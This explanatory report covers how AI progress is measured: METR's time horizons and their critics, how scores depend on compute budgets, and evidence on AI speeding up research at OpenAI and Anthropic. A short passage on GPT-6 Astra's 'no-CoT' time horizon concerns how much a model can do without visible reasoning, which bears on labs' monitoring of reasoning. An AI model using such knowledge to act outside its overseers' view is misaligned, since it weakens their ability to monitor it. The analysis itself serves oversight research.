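An index score of 150 means little to anyone who has not used models with similar scores. METR, a non-profit evaluator, offers a more intuitive unit, human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

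METR begins by paying skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do each task as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people need one hour and four hours, the task counts as two hours. For tasks without reliable timings it relies mainly on expert estimates. An agent then attempts every task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

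probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1 hour and 10 minutes.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them much faster. A model with that horizon does not have an even chance at every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed another third.

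Kwa, West and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In spring 2025 they estimated o3's horizon at about 110 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours and 49 minutes at the end of 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. Such estimates have informed safety judgements. In late 2025 METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was in line with the trend, and considered the model a low-risk step up from GPT-5.

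METR's task suite had too few long tasks to measure the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview precisely. METR estimated the horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, but only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people at least 16 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. When a model passes almost every task, METR has little basis for estimating the task length at which it would fail half the time. METR now marks all estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with that suite.

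On 20 November 2026 METR published a new round of tests of public models, including much longer and more open-ended tasks. The report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also warns that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker where success depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

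### How much weight a time horizon can bear

The estimates were uncertain even before the tasks ran out. Alexander Barry of METR (2026) reworked the Opus 4.6 result under different assumptions. Leaving out the tasks whose text is public lowered the model's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. He also changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. This should have raised the horizon, but it fell to 9 hours. The model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope more gently, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

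The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimates that one person's time on a task is within a factor of three of the "true" length in only about 80% of cases.

Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis made a more basic objection in their 2025 essay *The latest AI scaling graph*. They admired METR's tasks but thought the vertical axis of its graph made little sense, because how long a person takes on a task depends on many things besides how hard it is for a machine. Counting the words in a passage, for example, takes longer when the passage is longer. GPT-4's horizon was 4 minutes, but they argued that one could assemble two reasonable sets of tasks, one averaging 30 seconds and the other 20 minutes, and GPT-4 would get half of each right. They also objected that the graph does not show which tasks a computer will be able to do, and that people were applying a study of software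 to every kind of thinking.

METR concedes much of this. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026), one of the original study's main authors, writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. He still defends the rate of growth, because if a different choice of tasks made every model's horizon 40 times longer, the doubling time would stay the same.

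Later work mostly supports him on that point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the calculation with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Ho and colleagues' index uses no human times, yet it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85), which would be surprising if the axis were arbitrary.

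The distortion varies along the scale, however. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Data were also sparse between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models were advancing in 2025. *How to game the METR plot* counts just 14 tasks in that range.

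The trend continued, and faster than expected. Kwa reports that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the paper, when a seven-month doubling time would have given a factor of about 2.4. Marcus and Davis have a better case on other kinds of work, as the November results on judgement suggest. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than extrapolations from METR's graph imply. A lab can use the horizon to track how fast its models are improving at well-defined technical work. The horizon is poor evidence that a model can take over a particular job, especially one where a 50% success rate would be useless.

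### Scores depend on how much the model may spend

A trained model can use more compute on a question by reasoning for longer, trying several approaches or running many copies at once. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop reasoning models, argues in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026) that this has made a single score per benchmark misleading. GPT-5.5 looked only a few percentage points better than GPT-5.4 on some published tests. But GPT-5.4 had reasoned for much longer to get its scores, and GPT-5.5 was far ahead when both had equal time.

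For one of GPT-6 Astra's results, OpenAI reported the time per task as well as the score. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes a task, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Repeated attempts can make an even larger difference when something checks the answers automatically. Suppose a model solves a problem 2% of the time, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.98^n, or 18% for ten attempts and 87% for a hundred. The software around the model also affects its score. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 70.3% to 100% when the test ran with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

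Evaluators used to let a model continue until its score stopped rising. Brown says this no longer works, because with suitable software current models can keep improving on some benchmarks for weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute found models still improving at 100 million tokens. Tom Cunningham of METR (2026) therefore treats a score as a curve, s(x), where x is the amount spent. If the curve flattens early, one number is enough. Otherwise an evaluator can compare scores at a fixed budget or the cost of reaching a fixed score. Cunningham thinks that on most tasks today, agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones, so whether a model is better than an expert can depend on the budget.

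Researchers have also measured time horizons for models that must answer without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50% horizon under this restriction is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The researchers' median forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had been that such horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate matters to a lab that monitors its models by reading their reasoning, because it indicates how much a model can do without writing any.

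High spending is harder to account for in a release decision. Brown points out that most labs' safety policies require tests for dangerous abilities without specifying a budget, although a model can do a lot more with $10,000 than with $10, and still more with $10 million. A low score in a cheap test is weak evidence of what an attacker who can pay for a hundred attempts could do, particularly in hacking, where it is often obvious whether an attempt has worked. The lab has to decide whose budget to imitate, and a hostile government could outspend most test teams. Time is also short, since METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a time horizon and labs now often release models within weeks of each other.

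Brown suggests testing up to an affordable budget and projecting the rest of the curve, which he thinks is feasible because improvement tends to be gradual. He acknowledges that little research exists on how well such projections work. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic treats an outside tester's hacking results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because they were still improving at the token limit. A lab cannot assume that an expensive ability will stay expensive, because the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling quickly.

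### Milestones

Some labs have described progress by the new things a model can do. In July 2024 TechRadar's *OpenAI has a new scale* relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had divided the path to artificial general intelligence into five levels. The first level was chatbots. The second was systems that solve basic problems as well as a person with a PhD, which OpenAI claimed to be close to reaching. The third was agents that handle tasks alone, the fourth was systems that come up with new ideas, and the fifth was systems that do the work of whole organisations.

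There is no public sign that OpenAI still uses the levels. They would be hard to apply now, because AI abilities have not developed in the order the levels set out. OpenAI's models have produced new mathematics, which belongs on level four, but they still fail at many ordinary agent tasks, which belong on level three. The company's current goal is narrower. It wants to have an AI system that can do deep-learning and alignment research by March 2028.

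Open mathematical problems make better milestones in some respects. Models cannot have memorised the solutions, because none exist yet, and there is no maximum score. But each problem can be used only once, since later models may learn the published answer, and a list of successes does not show how many other problems a lab tried.

The date of a first success can also mislead about when models gained an ability. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Brown says that GPT-5.5, which was already public, could also do it with enough compute and the right software around it, so customers had access to the ability before anyone had spent enough to find it. OpenAI later reported how the probability of solving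 the problem changes with the compute a model may use, which gives other labs more to compare against than a single success.

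## Measuring how much AI speeds up the labs' own research

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what a model can do on assigned tasks. Labs also want to measure research acceleration, which is how much faster they make progress because their researchers use AI. If AI doubles the pace of research, a lab has half as long to test each model and prepare safeguards before a stronger one arrives. Enough acceleration would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same. OpenAI and Anthropic both published evidence on research acceleration in 2026, and METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data.

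### From AI use to better models

The published figures measure four different things: how much AI the researchers use, how much each person produces, how fast the research advances, and how fast the models become more capable. A large increase in one may mean only a small increase in the next.

Suppose a project takes ten days, five for coding and five for everything else, such as choosing what to test, waiting for a training run and interpreting the results. AI then makes the coding eight times faster. The project now takes 5 ÷ 8 + 5 days, or about 5.6, so the work as a whole goes only about 1.8 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share f of the work s times faster,

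overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

If coding takes half of a project's time, making it instant would only double the project's speed. If AI instead made 90% of the work eight times faster, the project would go 4.7 times as fast, so the share of the work AI can speed up matters more than how fast it does any one part.

Models improve partly because labs find better methods and partly because they train with more compute, so faster research speeds up only part of the improvement. If each accounts for half of a lab's usual yearly gain, a lab that finds better methods twice as fast gains only 1.5 times as much ability per year. To gain 1.9 times as much, METR's main estimate for Anthropic, it would have to find them 2.8 times as fast.

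### What OpenAI measures

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set the company two goals: an AI that could assist with research at the level of an intern by September 2026, and a stronger one that could work as a researcher by March 2028, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal. It defines a research intern as an AI that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and no limit on human help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

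Most of the September figures measure use. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth each used more than $7,000. Agents' output for the typical research employee had grown 124-fold since December, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. Until June, OpenAI's agents had run for fewer total hours than its research staff worked, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. As eWeek points out, this ratio shows how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Eight hours of agent time count as a full workday even if the agent spent them on a one-hour job or the researcher discarded the results.

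OpenAI also sorted the agents' work into six phases of AI research that Epoch AI had defined: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January. Code remained the largest category, and high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what they wrote. Researchers also asked their colleagues for less technical help. Posts on one of the main internal support channels declined, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments.

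Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. This metric comes closer to measuring research speed, but OpenAI's compute had also grown a great deal since 2025, and researchers with more chips can run more experiments even without agents.

In its November report, OpenAI estimated how often agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. A month after OpenAI announced that it had an automated intern, agents still failed to finish most of these tasks without help.

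Agents' success varied widely with the type of work. They completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. They succeeded at 72% of assignments to answer technical questions and 29% of those to build environments for training and testing models, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For broader categories of work, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

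These differences make the rise from 23% to 46% harder to interpret, because researchers choose what to delegate. For example, if agents' success rates stayed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks, increasing monitoring from 10% to 40% of the delegated work would raise overall success from 30% to 47%. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledges such changes may explain part of the gain. The success rate can also understate improvement, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder tasks of the same nominal length. OpenAI had already noticed in September that researchers were delegating more high-level work.

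The scoring method adds some uncertainty. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI agent classify past sessions as successes or failures, and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Well-defined tasks are more likely to have a clear outcome, so the true success rate across all work could be lower.

### What researchers would give up, and who had the ideas

To estimate the value of agents, OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. A team of ten that would accept losing four people must think that six people with agents do about as much as ten without. If output is proportional to staff, this implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, but respondents had to compare agents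 with something they know well. The result is far below what the growth in agent use might suggest.

Infobae reports that in a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model over a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. The poll didn't measure how much faster either option would make the research.

OpenAI also asked who had come up with the main ideas behind its recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, the pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named and said models had helped carry the ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but got it to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas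 behind both models.

Staff thought they were still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention. They complained that agents produced low-quality work that people had to check closely before running it at scale. One pretraining researcher had no confidence that the human advantage would last long. Such accounts depend on memory and on how people assign credit, and a few conversations about one model are weak evidence of a trend. But they concern the choice of what to work on, which counts of tokens and code barely measure.

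The November report also covers growth in model ability. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the two versions of the index may differ, but it doesn't suggest that the pace has doubled.

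### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's engineers typically merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. As of May, Claude wrote more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

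The figure also does not fit the example of the ten-day project, in which coding became eight times faster but each project still needed the same amount of code. That team would finish 1.8 times as many projects and so write 1.8 times as much code. To merge eight times as much, Anthropic's engineers must be putting much more code into each piece of research.

METR (2026) published a calculation in July by Thomas Kwa of what this might mean. In his model, researchers divide their time between coding and other work, and shift it as coding gets faster. How much they shift depends on how well extra code can take the place of other work, for example by running many automated tests instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution. If researchers began by spending half their time on each, the arithmetic of such a model is as follows:

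| Elasticity of substitution | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (extra code is a poor substitute) | 23 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 (researchers keep splitting their time evenly) | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 (extra code is a good substitute) | 4.8 times | 2.9 times |

Research output per person more than doubles in every row. If other work were a strict bottleneck, code output could not have more than doubled, no matter how fast coding became, unless engineers were writing unneeded code.

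Kwa considers a research uplift above 2 plausible, but says others at METR disagree. The weak point is the assumption that a line of code in 2026 is as useful as a line in 2024. If the amount of useful code grew only fourfold, the middle row would give an uplift of 2 instead of 2.8. A team may also use the extra code to try many more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. The model covers only what a researcher produces, so a shortage of chips could still hold back the lab.

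### Tests with a fixed task

Anthropic also gives each model it releases the same task, which avoids the problem of changing workloads. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, and the code must still pass fixed checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is strong evidence of progress on a narrow kind of work, in which the goal is clear and the model can time each attempt immediately.

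To test models' judgement, Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed each model the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the answer from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and the answer from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Since Anthropic selected moments when people had chosen badly, these scores do not show that Claude has better judgement than a researcher. The improvement between models is more informative, though it relies on Claude as the judge.

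Anthropic has also had agents run a whole project, which tested whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The scale ran from 0% (how well the weak supervisor did by itself) to 100% (how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers). Two researchers reached 23% in about a week. Claude agents reached 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed all the experiments themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the resulting method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

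Claude is still weak at choosing goals, which Anthropic acknowledges may be the most important part of the work. But it argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. If choosing goals is 5% of the work and AI makes the rest almost instant, the formula allows a twentyfold speed-up, at least until the lab runs short of chips.

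This argument depends on how much work needs human judgement once agents do the rest. When engineers get ten times as many results, someone has to decide which to trust. Anthropic expects human review to become a bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it, and it has begun to use Claude to review code too. In a retrospective test, automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

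### Can researchers judge their own speed?

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on projects they would have been doing anyway. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower but finds the overall claim plausible. According to The Indian Express, by October staff using the company's most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times the level without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

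Such estimates have a poor record. In a 2025 trial, METR asked 16 experienced developers to list real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, then randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Most chose a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes the result. The developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, but they took 19% longer with it and still believed afterwards that it had saved them 20%. Agents have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but people may still be bad at estimating how long they would have taken without help.

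That trial was one reason METR doubted a staff survey that Anthropic cited in its February 2026 risk report as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. In a May review, METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key area. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it can do the whole job.

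The dispute has gone on through several generations of models. *wunan's shortform*, a collection of posts on the forum LessWrong, relays figures from an earlier system card, in which heavy users of Claude reported a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. The gap suggests that a few people gave very high numbers. Commenters doubted the figures and cited METR's trial.

Outside estimates were much lower than the result of Anthropic's poll. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times as fast some months later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI risk, had expected an overall speed-up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Zvi.

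Anthropic's staff may have been right despite the gap between 1.6 and 4, because they estimated how much they produced. A person who supervises several agents can finish many minor jobs while the main project moves only slightly faster. In an example from Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors in April 2026, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so Anthropic did not save four years of research. In its own survey of AI use in May, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and about the value of what people produced. METR considers surveys flawed but useful, because they are cheap and can cover questions that would otherwise be very hard to study.

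### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

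The public sentence was literally true. But METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative and judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Zvi notes that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's findings, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more.

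METR published its own estimate on 5 November, after studying Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Its researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and compute, headcount, code output, spending on agents and internal staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key staff, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for such work, though labs give it access to models and let it use them for free.

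METR's main measurement is the growth of Anthropic's private capabilities index. It estimated that the index is growing at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Much of the evidence that the change is lasting comes from unreleased models, including three that finished training between July and October. METR dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic staff could use them. From public launches alone, the rise could have looked like a single jump with Mythos Preview.

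The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, which affects how far apart strong models are on the scale. Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The ratio also depends on the baseline, and Anthropic progressed relatively slowly for a while before late 2025. If the index rose by 10 points a year before the speedup and 19 after it, the ratio would be 1.9, but if the normal rate were 12 points, it would be only 1.6.

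METR based its overall assessment on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which matters because METR found a weakness in judgement in its November tests.

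### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A lab can also progress faster because it has more chips, more staff or better luck with its ideas. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change at Anthropic. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, about 80% by METR's subjective estimate. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI, and AI multiplies that rate by about 1.7.

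The 80% is much less certain than the index growth. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up AI had caused. One researcher said people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In a poll, staff estimated that they were 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, but this was an informal emoji vote on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Even if AI did make half of the research 12 times as fast, the research as a whole would go only about 1.8 times as fast.

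Staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI helping people, with some signs that agents would soon contribute more on their own. METR looked for bottlenecks that might stop the acceleration over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of new ideas, data, or compute for training and experiments. It found no significant bottleneck, but it changed its view of several possible ones as Anthropic supplied more information, and it isn't confident in its current assessment. Zvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. One year of data is weak support for that extrapolation, and METR may have missed a bottleneck that would end the trend.

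Readers cannot check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic could not change the conclusions, and METR was free to disclose where a redaction mattered. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, who also oversees its safety policy, agreed with many of the findings and accepted that the redactions make them harder to verify. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could give other labs a roadmap for going faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group* (2026).

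Zvi thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. He may be right, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the redacted material as open to several plausible interpretations, and notes that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The assessment is still better evidence than a company's own account, because METR saw the data and had no product to sell. But where the evidence is redacted, the public has to rely on METR's judgement.

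### Why OpenAI's figures look different

Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI's November report, published less than two weeks after METR's, should make people doubt METR's conclusion. OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace of research at Anthropic, something similar should be visible at OpenAI. Researchers' use of coding tools at OpenAI had grown about tenfold since July, and code per contributor about eightfold, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

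This is a serious objection, because experiments are closer than code to the work that improves a model. But a count of experiments gives a small test the same weight as a large run. If chips are the limit, researchers may use agents to design better experiments or catch mistakes before a run starts, which would improve the research without raising the count. OpenAI had also restricted some of its training work after the security incident in July. Its documented working time on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, through new hires and transfers. Some of that work makes models safer without making them more capable or increasing the number of experiments.

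OpenAI's index growth, about 17% above Epoch AI's rate, also looks small beside METR's figure of 1.9 for Anthropic, but the two comparisons use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with the company's earlier record, which included a slow period, while Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year already covers much of the time in which labs were speeding up. OpenAI's chief scientist also says automation played only a smaller role in his company's pretraining gains of 2026. He and METR may both be right, since OpenAI and Anthropic started from different positions and use AI differently.

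Naam argues that the gap between tests and daily work is also widening. From June to October, the length of tasks that agents inside OpenAI could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from METR's time-horizon graph would predict. He used little or no Anthropic data because the company had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. In his November statement, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would report within weeks on how fast AI is progressing inside the company.

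## Choosing research projects and dividing computing power

AI agents let researchers turn ideas into experiments faster, but every experiment needs chips, and frontier labs don't have enough of them for all the projects their staff propose. OpenAI's leaders have described, mostly in interviews, how they choose between projects, and have given more detail than leaders at other labs.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a 2025 interview that senior leaders, including Sam Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, decide how to split compute between research and products. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, then divide the research share. In Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, recorded when GPT-5.5 came out, Brockman says the company's most intense internal conversations are about these allocations, because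 a team's productivity depends directly on how much compute it has.

### Ranking 300 projects

Every one to two months, Chen and Pachocki review a spreadsheet of about 300 OpenAI projects and rank them. Chen described the process in *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), when OpenAI had a research staff of about 500, or fewer than two people per project. He and Pachocki tell staff what the priorities are and allocate chips accordingly. Chen said the hardest decision is telling a team that OpenAI can't fund its project for now. Researchers sometimes try to get around the ranking through what he called "backroom deals" for chips.

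By June 2026 the process had become more centralised. In *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026), Chen said that each research group contributes three to five main bets to the company's plan. One group works on pretraining, another on reinforcement learning, and a third on alignment and the last stages of training. Leaders assign large blocks of compute to the main bets and give managers flexible pools to spend on ideas they believe in. These pools let managers fund ideas that leaders would miss because only someone close to the work can judge them. Assigning all compute this way, however, might spread it across hundreds of projects too small to show whether their ideas work at scale. Chen said that several core parts of the plan began with a researcher whose evidence changed the leaders' minds.

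In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki says OpenAI protects long-term work by reserving a large block of compute for the methods it expects to scale best. He concedes that this is not always the most efficient use, since the same chips could slightly speed up many smaller projects. But he says a company that always chose quick gains would never have enough compute left for its most important work. He asks whether the team understands why a method works, whether it will scale, and whether later research can build on it, and he ranks one-off improvements lower.

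Research managers used to be able to ignore the quality of the current model and give people time to think. That has become harder to defend now that models do part of the research. Pachocki says the current model's quality helps determine how fast all research goes, so a short-term improvement can also speed up long-term projects.

Chen says OpenAI does not plan its research around its rivals, and that finding the next major method matters more than an update that puts a lab ahead for a few weeks. Rivals have had more influence on its product priorities. Brockman acknowledges that OpenAI fell behind in making its coding models usable on real, messy software, and says it became serious about this only in mid-2025. Labs also don't always give their announced priorities the computing power to match. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never delivered the compute it had promised to its Superalignment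 team, which worked on controlling future AI systems.

Anthropic has disclosed less about how it ranks projects. Its IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026, describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" but does not explain how the company divides it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. The company is clearer about its goal. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this. A project that makes Claude better at AI research therefore has value to Anthropic beyond its effect on customers.

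Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said on the company's podcast in late 2025 that about half of its effort goes into scaling and half into new ideas. That split may not match how DeepMind divides its chips, and the remark doesn't show how it chooses between new ideas.

### What a small trial is worth

Labs test most ideas on small models first because a full-size run is expensive and most ideas fail. Suppose a full-size run costs 100, pays 300 if the idea works, and has a 30% chance of working. The expected payoff is 90, so a lab that skips the small test loses 10 on average.

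Now suppose a pilot costs 2 and gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether the idea is good or bad. Out of 100 such ideas, 30 are good and the pilot passes 24 of them. It also passes 14 of the 70 bad ones. If the lab runs only the ideas that pass, its average gain per idea is

0.24 × 300 − 0.38 × 100 − 2 = 32

The pilot turns an expected loss of 10 into an expected gain of 32. The lab abandons 62 of the 100 ideas, including six good ones, and more than a third of its large runs still fail. The pilot doesn't need to be very accurate to be worthwhile. If it is right with probability q, the expected gain is 130q − 72, which is positive when q is at least 56%.

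The calculation assumes that the pilot's errors are the same for good and bad ideas. If results change with scale, that assumption can be wrong in either direction.

| Type of pilot | Good ideas that pass | Bad ideas that pass | Average gain per idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally reliable for good and bad ideas | 80% | 20% | 32 |
| Small-scale gains often fade in large models | 80% | 50% | 11 |
| The benefit appears only in large models | 20% | 20% | −4 |

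Microsoft AI often found that the benefit of a new design shrank as compute grew, which matches the middle row. The bottom row describes an idea such as a training method that works only if the model is already capable. If a small model fails every task, the method has nothing to reward, and a lab that relied only on small trials would reject it.

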